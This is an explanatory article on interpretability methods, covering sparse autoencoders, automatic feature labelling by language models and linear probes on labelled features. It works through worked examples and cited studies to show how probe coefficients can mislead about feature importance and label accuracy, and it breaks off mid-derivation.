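# Linear probes on automatically labelled features: what their coefficients show about classification and about the labels

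## What are learned features, automatic labels and linear probes?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, including those behind today's language models. Many researchers break a model's internal activity into thousands of learned features and have a second language model write a short description of each. One way to check the descriptions is to train a simple classifier on the features and see which ones get the largest weights. If the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the features with the largest weights should have descriptions related to praise or complaint. If a feature described as "names of French towns" had a large weight, the description might be wrong, or the reviewers might have liked French films.

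Film reviews have long been used to test classifiers. The 2002 paper *Thumbs up?* tried three machine-learning methods on them. All three beat human-produced baselines but did worse than such methods usually do at sorting texts by topic, partly because people can express opinions in neutral words. "How could anyone sit through this movie?" contains no plainly negative word, so a classifier needs more than a list of negative words. The activity inside a language model is one possible source of that information.

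### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. In the simplest case, each position in the list belongs to one neuron, or unit. A neuron responds to "superb" and not to "Tuesday" if its activation is high on the first word and near zero on the second.

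A model would be easy to read if every neuron stood for one thing, and occasionally a neuron does. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an older type of language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, then fitted a classifier to its 4,096 units. They inspected how much each unit contributed and found a single unit that tracked sentiment. A cut-off on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of the reviews in a standard IMDB film-review test, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

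Most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A large weight on this neuron in a review classifier would be almost useless as an explanation, because nobody could tell which of the four kinds of text accounted for it.

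### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

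$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here x is the language model's activations for one token and z holds the activations of the features, one number each. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then adds up the active features to produce x̂, an approximate copy of x. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, meaning the pattern across neurons which that feature contributes when it is active. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to minimise

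$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the copy and the original. The second term penalizes active features by adding up their activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations for each token, partly because the penalty makes all activations too small.

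The intuition for why sparsity gives readable features, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a collection of texts may span a huge number of concepts while any single sentence contains very few. On the word "superb" in a film review, a good SAE might activate features for praise, acting and adjectives, and few others. The total number of features can still be very large. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

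None of this guarantees that a feature means anything. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that the training objective rewards good copies and few active features. An SAE can achieve both without recovering any real structure. The copies also lose information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers also choose the number of features. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of several sizes and found that features in the smaller ones split into features for sub-topics in the larger ones. "Praise" could be one feature in one SAE and a dozen in another, and neither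 count would be more correct.

### How a language model writes a label

An SAE's features are numbered but not labelled, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. There can be millions of them, too many to label by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated this work for neurons. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier model, and then scored the explanations. The great majority scored poorly. Researchers have since applied the method to SAE features, where it works better.

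Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they picked 40 short passages, highlighted the tokens where it was active, and listed the strength of each activation. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, received the passages and described their common pattern. The cost was about $200 per million features.

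Other pipelines add passages where the feature is inactive. O'Neill and colleagues, who worked with scientific abstracts, showed the labelling model the five abstracts with the strongest activations together with random ones that had none. The added passages help the model avoid descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active on "a superb turn by the lead", "a magnificent score" and "the cast is flawless". The description "film reviews" fits all three, but it also fits "the second act drags" and "the film opens in Paris", where the feature is inactive. "Strong praise" is a better description because it fits only the first three.

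The description also depends on which active passages are used. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples yields concise, specific descriptions that miss many weaker activations, while using examples from the whole range can yield descriptions too broad to be informative. The research group EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier, which can fail by covering inactive passages or by missing active ones. For a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" covers every active passage but also many inactive ones, while "stop after don't" covers only active passages but misses those with "won't".

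Most scores for these descriptions come from a label-only test, in which a judge, usually another language model, sees the description but not the activations and must say which texts the feature responds to. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the judge picks out whole passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Embedding scoring uses a model to turn the description and each passage into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are, so it needs no verdict from a judge. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the passages that activate the feature. In generation scoring, a model writes new texts to match the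 description, and researchers count how many activate the feature. Intervention scoring concerns the feature's effects rather than what activates it, so researchers alter the feature while the model writes and measure how well the description fits the change in the output.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) named 11,082 features of a Llama model for use on clinical-trial documents. It kept a name only if a second model could use the name alone to identify the held-out passages where the feature was active. About one in six names (1,772) met the strict threshold of a correlation of 0.7 or more.

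### Linear probes and their coefficients

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations or on its features. It is usually a logistic regression. For film reviews, each feature first needs one number per review, for instance its highest activation on any token. Write z_j for that number. The probe then computes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

where p is the probability that the review is positive. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero at even odds. The intercept b is the starting point for a review with no active features, and w_j is the coefficient of feature j: the change in log-odds per unit of that feature with the others held fixed.

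Suppose b is −0.3, a feature for strong praise has coefficient 1.2 and activation 2, and a feature for complaints about length has coefficient −0.9 and activation 1. The log-odds are −0.3 + 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.2, which is a probability of about 77%. Raising the praise feature's activation by one unit adds 1.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and raises the probability to about 92%.

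People have long read such coefficients as explanations. *Regularised Text Logistic Regression* (2020) used words as inputs and identified the important ones in TripAdvisor reviews of restaurants and hotels. Coefficients on SAE features are harder to interpret, because anyone can check whether a review contains the word "delicious", but a feature's description is another model's guess at what its activations represent.

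With thousands of features and perhaps a few thousand reviews, a probe with no penalty on its coefficients would fit chance patterns in the training data. A penalty reduces this overfitting. The L1 penalty adds λ∑|w_j| to the prediction error that training minimises, and it sets most coefficients to exactly zero. In Shen's probe for whether a clinical trial would run to completion, 162 of the 1,772 features kept a nonzero coefficient. The L2 penalty adds λ∑w_j² instead. It shrinks large coefficients the most but seldom makes any of them exactly zero, so nearly every feature keeps a small coefficient. The SAE's own training objective often contains a similar sum, but it penalises feature activations and doesn't involve the probe's target.

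Researchers often measure how well a probe predicts by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an L1-penalised probe to tell AI-written text from human text. On data like its training data, the probe reached an AUC of 0.971 with all the features of a ready-made SAE. It still reached 0.952 with only the features whose descriptions scored above 0.7, so limiting the probe to readable features lowered its AUC only slightly in that task.

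### Two meanings of "label"

In most of machine learning, a label is the correct answer for an example in a dataset, such as "positive" for a review. In interpretability, it is often a description of a feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses dataset labels to produce feature labels, by matching the predictions of a one-feature probe on an SAE feature with the labels of a dataset. A probe trained on the same dataset labels cannot then provide independent evidence for the feature's description, and this circularity is easy to miss because both are called labels.

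Here "label" always means the description of a feature, and "target" means the answer the classifier must predict. "Feature" means one learned dimension of the SAE, which many papers call a "latent".

### Three claims in one coefficient

Suppose the film-review probe gives its largest positive coefficient to a feature labelled "strong praise". The conclusion that the language model detects praise and judges reviews by it combines three claims: the feature predicts the target, the label describes the feature, and the language model uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar separation for sentiment and argue that each kind of claim needs its own test.

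Evidence that the feature predicts the target comes from testing the probe on reviews it was not trained on. A feature needs only a statistical link to the target to predict it. If happy reviewers type more exclamation marks, a feature for exclamation marks can help predict whether a reviewer is happy.

Whether the label is right depends on the feature's activations, so a label-only test can check it without film reviews. If the passages in the labelling prompt happened to be enthusiastic, the exclamation-mark feature might well have received the label "strong praise". It would then top the probe's list, and its coefficient would look sensible even though the label was false.

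Testing whether a model uses a feature requires intervening on the model. The usual method is ablation, which means setting the feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average, and measuring what changes. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated a single sentiment direction in a model's activations, which they had found without an SAE. On one-sentence film reviews, ablating it removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. With a loss of that size, a model that scored 90% where guessing gives 50% would fall to about 60%. Radford and colleagues instead fixed their sentiment unit at a positive or a negative value, and the model wrote reviews to match. Ordinary labels offer no such evidence. OpenAI conceded that its explanations describe a correlation with the input text and leave out any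 downstream effects.

Some applications don't need to show that the model uses the features a probe reads. Shen's probe reads features from a Llama model and passes the findings to a different model, which makes the forecast, so it hardly matters whether Llama would have used those features itself. Problems arise when evidence for one claim is treated as evidence for another. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) trained a logistic regression on 512 SAE features to predict sentiment, with a training accuracy of 77.4%. The feature with the highest predictive statistic was active on 74% of the inputs, and the paper suggests that it "encodes a broadly relevant sentiment pattern". The statistic is evidence that the feature helps predict sentiment, but a feature active on so many texts could be responding to sentiment, text length or some pattern of punctuation. Telling these apart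 would require a test of its activations, and finding out whether the model relies on the feature would require an ablation.

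## How is a probe on labelled features built and read?

A finished probe on labelled features is a list of coefficients with a label beside each. Take an invented probe that sorts online reviews into positive and negative. Each feature counts as 1 if it is active in the review and 0 if it isn't, the intercept is 0.2, and three features have nonzero coefficients:

| Label | Coefficient |
|---|---|
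| complaint | −1.5 |
| praise | +1.2 |
| restaurants | +0.1 |

A review that praises a restaurant activates "praise" and "restaurants". The log-odds that it is positive are 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.5, a probability of about 0.82. If the reviewer also complains about the bill, "complaint" subtracts 1.5, so the log-odds fall to zero and the probability to 0.5. A reader of the list would conclude that praise and complaints determine the outcome and that restaurants barely matter.

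To produce such a list, researchers run texts through a language model, turn each text into one number per feature, choose which features to keep, fit the probe and rank the coefficients. The choices made at each step can change which labels the reader sees.

### A forerunner with built-in names

People interpreted classifiers through named features before language models wrote the names. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, started from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar words. These embeddings were dense, meaning that every word used all 300 numbers, and no single number had an obvious interpretation. Templeton rewrote each embedding as a weighted sum of a few other words' embeddings and grammatical properties, chosen from 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives and 11 properties such as "plural noun". For example, "carbon" became 0.79 × nitrogen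 + 0.3 × fossil + 0.13 × wood, plus smaller terms and some grammatical ones.

These building blocks are the features, and each had a name by construction. Templeton made the "nitrogen" feature from the embedding of the word "nitrogen", so nobody had to look at what activated it and guess a description.

To classify IMDB film reviews, Templeton added up the new vectors of all the words in each review and fitted a logistic regression to the sums. In the resulting equation for the log-odds of a positive review, the coefficients largest in magnitude were −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible", +150 for "fabulous" and −140 for "dull".

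The coefficients are huge because the feature values are tiny. A review can score highly on "dreadful" without containing that word, if it contains other words whose equations include "dreadful", so the coefficients aren't weights on word counts.

With about 127 nonzero features per word, the probe on the readable features was more accurate than a probe on the dense vectors. It classified 87.51% of the IMDB reviews correctly, against 85.35% for the dense vectors. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, it scored 86.2% against 84.2%. A sparser version, with about 20 nonzero features per word, reached 86.46% on IMDB but fell just below the dense vectors on TREC, with 84.0%.

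The first 23 terms of the IMDB equation made sense to Templeton, with positive words pushing towards "positive" and negative words away from it. The 24th was +74 · shall, which has no obvious connection to a good review. Templeton looked up the words with the highest values on that feature and found "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". The feature seemed to track a formal, somewhat archaic tone, which angry internet comments probably lack. The name "shall" correctly recorded how Templeton had made the feature, but a reader could learn almost nothing from it about why the feature helped. An SAE label is weaker than such a name because it is a guess made after the feature has been learned.

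### From a text to one number per feature

With an SAE, the first step is to run every text through the language model, record the activations at one layer and pass them through the SAE's encoder. The choice of layer matters a great deal. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 grade 1,600 news summaries that human experts had also rated. They looked for features that were active more often on summaries with high ratings than on those with low ratings, or the reverse. For coherence, they found none at layer 16, 3 at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53.

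The encoder gives each feature a value on every token, but the probe needs one value per feature for each text. Pooling combines the token values, usually by taking the last token's value, the maximum, the mean or the sum. Two invented reviews illustrate the differences. Review A has 10 tokens, and a "praise" feature activates at 4 on one of them. Review B has 100 tokens, and the same feature activates at 0.5 on twelve. The feature is off on the last token of both reviews.

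| Pooling | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 |

A scores far higher than B for praise when we use the maximum or the mean, but B scores higher when we use the sum, mostly because it is longer. Sums therefore tend to favour features that respond a little to many tokens, and almost any such feature could gain a positive coefficient in a dataset where positive reviews are longer. The maximum favours features with one strong response, and a single unusually high activation can determine its value.

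Using the last token is common, though it may look odd after this table. In these language models, the activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it, so those at the last token can summarise the whole text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the last token for most of their probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets. No option is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared them for detecting environmental, social and governance content in text, and found that the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for the other two.

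Reading features at the last token also affects which labels appear, however. Haldar and colleagues recorded features at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the model gives its grade. Of the 140 distinct features they selected, 36 had labels about numbers and quantities, the largest group they could identify. A few labels mentioned rating scales. The researchers attribute this to the position, because a model that is about to write a number should have number features active. A list from that token may describe the act of grading more than the quality of the summary, and pooling over the summary's own tokens might well have produced different labels.

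After pooling, some researchers binarise the values, replacing each with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, a systematic comparison of designs. They used three versions of the language model Gemma 2, with ready-made SAEs at early, middle and late layers. For each text, they summed either all feature activations over the tokens or only those of the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token. (They call the second method max pooling, but it differs from the maximum over tokens described above.) They then fitted a logistic regression to either the raw sums or binarised sums, with a threshold of 1. They chose the binarised sum of all activations as their default because its accuracy remained good and it needed less computation.

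Binarising makes a coefficient easier to read. In the invented probe at the start, "praise" adds 1.2 to the log-odds when it is on and nothing when it is off. Without binarisation, a review with a praise activation of 3 would get 3.6 from that feature, and its probability with "restaurants" at 1 would be about 0.98. But binarising also makes faint and strong praise count the same. Under the rule of Gallifant and colleagues, the feature would be on for both invented reviews in the table, though B reaches the threshold only by accumulating weak activations.

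### Which features enter the probe

An SAE can have 16,000 features or half a million, and most have nothing to do with the task. Researchers usually discard the bulk of them before fitting. The standard rule compares class means. For feature j, it takes the average pooled value over the positive texts and over the negative texts, and computes

$$d_j = \left|\,\bar z_j^{\,+} - \bar z_j^{\,-}\right|$$

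The probe uses only the features with the largest d_j. Kantamneni and colleagues kept 16 features for a probe that was easy to interpret and 128 for better predictions. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) kept 1,000 of an SAE's roughly 512,000 features, partly to save computation. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) used the same kind of rule.

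The rule is sensitive to scale. Suppose feature P is active on 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, always with an activation of 10, while feature Q is active on 90% and 10%, always with an activation of 1. Q is the better clue, but P ranks higher because d is 2 for P and 0.8 for Q. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first fixes this. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, P then scores 0.4 and Q scores 1.6. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, standardise before they compare the means, so that features with large raw activations don't dominate the ranking.

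At this stage, Haldar and colleagues counted how often a feature was active and ignored how strongly. They selected a feature if the share of its activations that fell on highly rated summaries differed enough from the overall share of such summaries, and if the difference was statistically significant. The significance test matters for rare features. If half of all summaries were highly rated, a feature active on only five, all of them highly rated, would look like a perfect sign of quality but fail the test, because this could too easily happen by chance (p = 0.0625). They selected between 42 and 87 features for each quality criterion in Gemma 3, but only 2 to 5 on average when they shuffled the ratings at random, so probably few of the selected features were due to chance. For the probe itself, they used the full activation values.

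Any rule of this kind uses the targets, so researchers have to apply it to the training texts alone. If they also use the test texts to choose the features, the probe's test score will be too high.

Some filters also use the labels. Before comparing any means, Feldman and colleagues removed features whose labels contained words such as "punctuation", "code" or "math", because they considered these probably spurious. This was sensible for finding features worth manipulating in experiments on how people respond to text, but it would be a poor start for checking labels. Before the probe was fitted, the filter would remove a feature that responds to insults but is mislabelled "punctuation", as well as a punctuation feature that really does predict the target. The remaining list would therefore make the features look more sensible than they are.

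### Fitting, ranking and reading

The remaining features go into a logistic regression, usually with an L1 penalty. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features with a nonzero coefficient. In the invented review probe, "restaurants", with a coefficient of +0.1, would probably be the first to drop to zero.

To set the strength, researchers fit the probe at several values and compare the results on validation data, which are texts not used in the fitting. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. Feldman and colleagues used K-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training data into K parts, held out each part in turn and averaged the results. Both procedures select the strength by how well the probe predicts, without considering how easy it is to read. If one setting gave an AUC of 0.93 with 40 features and another gave 0.92 with 9, researchers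 following either procedure would choose the first, leaving readers with 31 more labels to interpret for a gain of 0.01 in AUC.

The kind of penalty affects the list of features more than the probe's accuracy. *Investigating task-specific prompts* found no difference in performance between L1 and L2. Gallifant and colleagues used L2 on all of an SAE's features, which leaves thousands of small coefficients, so they had to cut the list off at an arbitrary point, such as the top 20.

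Researchers usually rank features by the absolute value of their coefficients, which puts strong evidence for and against the target in one list. In the invented probe, this puts "complaint" first. Ranking by signed value would put it last, and a reader who checked only the top would miss the most influential feature. A coefficient's size isn't a simple measure of importance, because it depends on the feature's units and on which other features are in the probe.

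Because of that dependence, Feldman and colleagues fitted probes with the top 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 features and ranked each feature by its median position across the fits. Suppose one feature comes 2nd, 3rd, 2nd, 4th and 3rd, while another comes 1st, 1st, 30th, 45th and 60th. Their median positions are 3 and 30, so the steadier feature ranks higher, even though the other one tops the list in the 16-feature probe.

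The selection rule and the coefficients can also rank features differently. In a toxic-comment task, Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 features with the largest difference in class means to the 20 that mattered most in a probe on all features. Both lists came from the same texts and SAE. As the amount of training data increased, the lists shared fewer features, and eventually none.

The last step is to look up the labels. Many researchers take them from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatic labels for the features of many SAEs. Of the 140 features that Haldar and colleagues selected, 27 had no label on the site. Other features have labels that seem unrelated to the task. Gallifant and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a version of Gemma 2 would answer a question correctly, and one probe's top ten features included two labelled "car dealership and financing-related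 terminology" and "periods at the end of sentences". Either label could be wrong, or the feature could reflect a quirk of the dataset or be a real clue that nobody has understood. Haldar and colleagues point out that when a model writes a label from general web text, the label describes how the feature behaves on that text, and the feature may play a different role in a specialised task.

Feldman and colleagues chose their final features by hand, keeping those that ranked consistently high and had labels clearly connected to the topic. This suits their aim of designing experiments. But a reader who sees only a hand-picked list can't tell what proportion of the high-ranking features had odd labels, and that proportion is a large part of the evidence about the labels.

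### One set of coefficients per class

Sentiment has two classes, so one set of coefficients is enough. Topic classification needs more. *AG News*, a standard collection of news articles, has four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model trained to sort these articles. For each article the model computes a score for every topic, and the highest score wins. A linear probe on SAE features can work the same way. The score for class c is

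$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, z_j$$

and the probability of the class is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

Each feature now has four coefficients instead of one. Here are two invented features, both either on or off:

| Label | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match results | −0.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| company earnings | −0.6 | −0.8 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

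An article about a football club's annual accounts might activate both features. If all the intercepts are zero, its scores are −1.0 for World, 1.2 for Sports, 0.4 for Business and −0.6 for Sci/Tech. Sports is then the most likely topic, at about 58%, followed by Business at about 26%.

A feature's coefficients are meaningful only relative to each other. "Company earnings" raises the log-odds of Business against Sports by 1.3 − (−0.8) = 2.1, but the log-odds of Business against Sci/Tech by only 1.2. Adding 5 to every coefficient in its row would not change the probabilities, so a large coefficient for Business is informative only if the other three are smaller.

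An alternative is to fit a separate yes-or-no probe for each class against all the others. Templeton presents the TREC results in this form, with an equation for the log-odds that a question asks for a person's name. "Poet" (+51) and "songwriter" (+49) are easy to understand. The largest term, −77 · wonder, is harder to interpret, and a reader with only the equation might invent an explanation about curiosity. The "wonder" feature helped to represent words such as "how" and "why" but not "who", so it could rule out questions that don't ask for a person. Templeton thought this use was probably noise.

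More classes also mean more coefficients to read. One dataset that Gallifant and colleagues used has 77 classes of banking queries, so a probe on an SAE with 16,384 features has about 1.26 million coefficients. Preselecting features by the difference between class means also gets harder, because that difference needs exactly two groups. Researchers can compare each class with all the rest, but a feature that separates Sports from everything else may be useless for telling World from Business, so each class needs its own list of features.

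When the targets are ordered, a probe can use a single set of coefficients for all of them. Haldar and colleagues predicted ratings from 1 to 5 with an ordinal regression, which uses cut-off points to divide a single scale into five ratings. A positive coefficient means that the feature moves the prediction towards a higher rating.

### Single features and decision trees

The simplest probe has only one feature. Gao and colleagues used such probes to judge their SAEs on 61 yes-or-no tasks. For each task they fitted a separate logistic regression to every feature, with one coefficient w and one intercept b, and kept the feature with the lowest prediction error:

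$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

Here y is the target, 1 or 0, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. For z_i, Gao and colleagues used the feature's value before the SAE sets weak features to zero. If an SAE has a good sentiment feature, at least one feature i should do well on a sentiment task. The method's main weakness, which they note, is that it assumes researchers know in advance which features a good SAE should contain.

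A single-feature probe is easy to read because it has only one label and one coefficient, but the coefficient's sign still matters. For the task of recognising male historical figures, the best single feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found was active on references to women. That label makes sense for the task if the coefficient is negative.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) tried two other ways to pick a feature for recognising a word's first letter. One took the feature with the highest positive weight in an L1-penalised probe, and the other took the feature whose encoder direction was closest to that of a probe on the raw activations. The results were nearly identical. With thousands of candidates, though, some feature will do well by luck on any small set of texts. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) guards against this by choosing one feature and its sign for each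 class on 600 texts and testing that choice on 1,200 others.

Decision trees have no coefficients. A tree classifies an example by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature's value is above 0.3, and the result of each test determines the next. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) used trees to find features associated with successful research. They started from 38,639 computer-science papers and predicted whether a paper was in the top or bottom quarter for citations and, separately, for two measures of the journal's standing. Gemma 2 wrote a three-sentence summary of each paper, and the researchers averaged the SAE features over the summary's tokens. The summaries were of similar length, so text length did not distort the averages. But the features describe Gemma's summary, so the tree could not use anything Gemma left out.

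The trees predicted citations correctly about 68% of the time and the journal measures 73–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They are also short; for example, with one combination of model and SAE, the citation tree used five features. One of these was "academic survey and reviews", which was associated with more citations. The label is believable because surveys tend to attract citations.

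McCoubrey and colleagues used Neuronpedia to see what activated each feature, and compared papers on which its values were very different, rather than simply copying the labels. Even so, they marked 5 of the 15 entries in their citation results as ambiguous, including one for a feature that seemed to respond to the length of the text. Feature 12691 in the smaller model's SAE was useful for all three predictions. Its description is "terms and phrases used in physics" in the citation results, "academic style language" in the results for one journal measure and "complex academic language" in those for the other.

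## What does the size of a coefficient measure?

The largest coefficient in a probe need not belong to the most important feature. A coefficient's size depends on the feature's unit, the other features in the probe, the texts in the training data, and the SAE the researchers used.

### Units and frequency

Suppose a "praise" feature has a coefficient of 1.2. If we divided all its activations by 10, the best coefficient would be 12 and every prediction would stay the same. SAE features differ in scale for reasons unrelated to the task, so their raw coefficients aren't comparable. An L1 penalty would also be ten times larger for the rescaled feature with the same effect on the predictions, so the probe could drop the feature only because its activations are small.

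Binarising gives every feature the same unit, but the features still differ in frequency. A feature with a coefficient of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20 when it is present. If it is present in only 0.5% of texts, it does nothing for the other 99.5%. For a binary feature with coefficient w that is present in a share p of the texts, the standard deviation of its contribution to the log-odds is

$$|w|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

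For the rare feature this is 3 × 0.071, or about 0.21. A feature with a coefficient of 0.5 that is present in 60% of texts gives 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The common feature spreads the predictions slightly more, even though its coefficient is a sixth as large.

The same thing happens in real probes. Shen predicted how many participants clinical trials would enrol, as well as whether they would finish. The enrolment probe predicts the logarithm of enrolment, so each coefficient corresponds to a factor that multiplies the estimate. The third-largest coefficient is for a feature marking death as an event in the trial's outcomes or statistical assumptions. It multiplies the estimate by 1.27, but only 4% of protocols have the feature. A feature for "intervention protocols with precise numeric parameters" has a smaller coefficient, equivalent to a factor of 0.82, but is present in 27% of protocols.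 Using the formula above, the spread is about 0.05 for the death feature and 0.09 for the numeric-parameters feature. The death feature has the smallest spread of the ten features with the largest coefficients.

### Four measures of importance

In an invented example, a probe classifies film reviews as positive or negative using two binary features. "Best film ever" is present in 0.95% of positive reviews and 0.05% of negative ones, and "praise" is present in 66% and 54%. If the two classes are equally large and the features are independent within each class, the coefficients are about 3 for "best film ever" and 0.5 for "praise".

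| Measure | "best film ever" | "praise" |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Coefficient × difference in class means | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy lost without the feature | 0.15 points | 5.7 points |

The standardised coefficient is the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation. The third measure, summed over all features, equals the average gap in log-odds between the two classes, so each feature's value is its contribution to that gap.

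For the last measure, we refit the probe without the feature and see how much its accuracy drops. "Best film ever" changes the probe's classification only for the few reviews that have it but lack "praise", so removing it hardly lowers accuracy.

The best measure depends on the question. The coefficient of 3 is the right number for explaining why the probe was so confident about a review containing "best film ever", but it is badly misleading as a measure of what the probe mostly relies on.

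When a probe has only one feature, there is little room for disagreement. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that for a given activation and target, the correlation between them determines the coefficient of a least-squares probe after rescaling. With a binary target, so does the difference in class means. The more serious disagreements arise when a probe has several features that are correlated with each other. (None of these measures gives the effect of a feature on the language model itself, which requires an intervention.)

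### A large weight on an unrelated feature

Neuroscientists have the same problem with classifiers that read brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that such classifiers can put large weights on measurement channels that contain nothing about the task. Their simplest example has two channels:

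$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here s is the signal that the classifier should recover and d is a disturbance, such as a heartbeat. A linear classifier computes

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

This equals s only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The second channel contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the disturbance. Such a variable is called a suppressor.

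Text features can do the same. Suppose that "positive words" responds to cheerful language anywhere in a film review, while "happy plot" responds only to cheerful events in the story. Praise from the reviewer adds 2 to "positive words", and a happy plot adds 3 to both features. These four kinds of review are equally common:

| Review | "positive words" | "happy plot" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
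| Praise, happy plot | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Praise, grim plot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Complaint, happy plot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Complaint, grim plot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With "positive words" alone, any cut-off gets at least one kind of review wrong, because a complaint about a happy film scores higher than praise for a grim one. Subtracting "happy plot" separates praise from complaint perfectly, so the probe gives the two features coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Half the reviews of happy films are positive, the same as for grim films. But a reader who saw the large negative coefficient for "happy plot" might wrongly conclude that reviewers dislike happy films, even though both features are labelled correctly.

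The measures in the previous table now give conflicting results for "happy plot". Its average is 1.5 in both classes, so the coefficient times the difference in class means is zero. But removing it lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%. Both results are right, because the probe needs the feature even though the feature alone doesn't help predict the target.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation of its output with the class to 0.92.

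### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the features, w for the weights and ŝ for the classifier's output. The pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's output, so the pattern shows which features rise and fall with the output. In the four reviews, the reviewer's praise has a variance of 1 and the happy plot a variance of 2.25, and the two are independent. This gives

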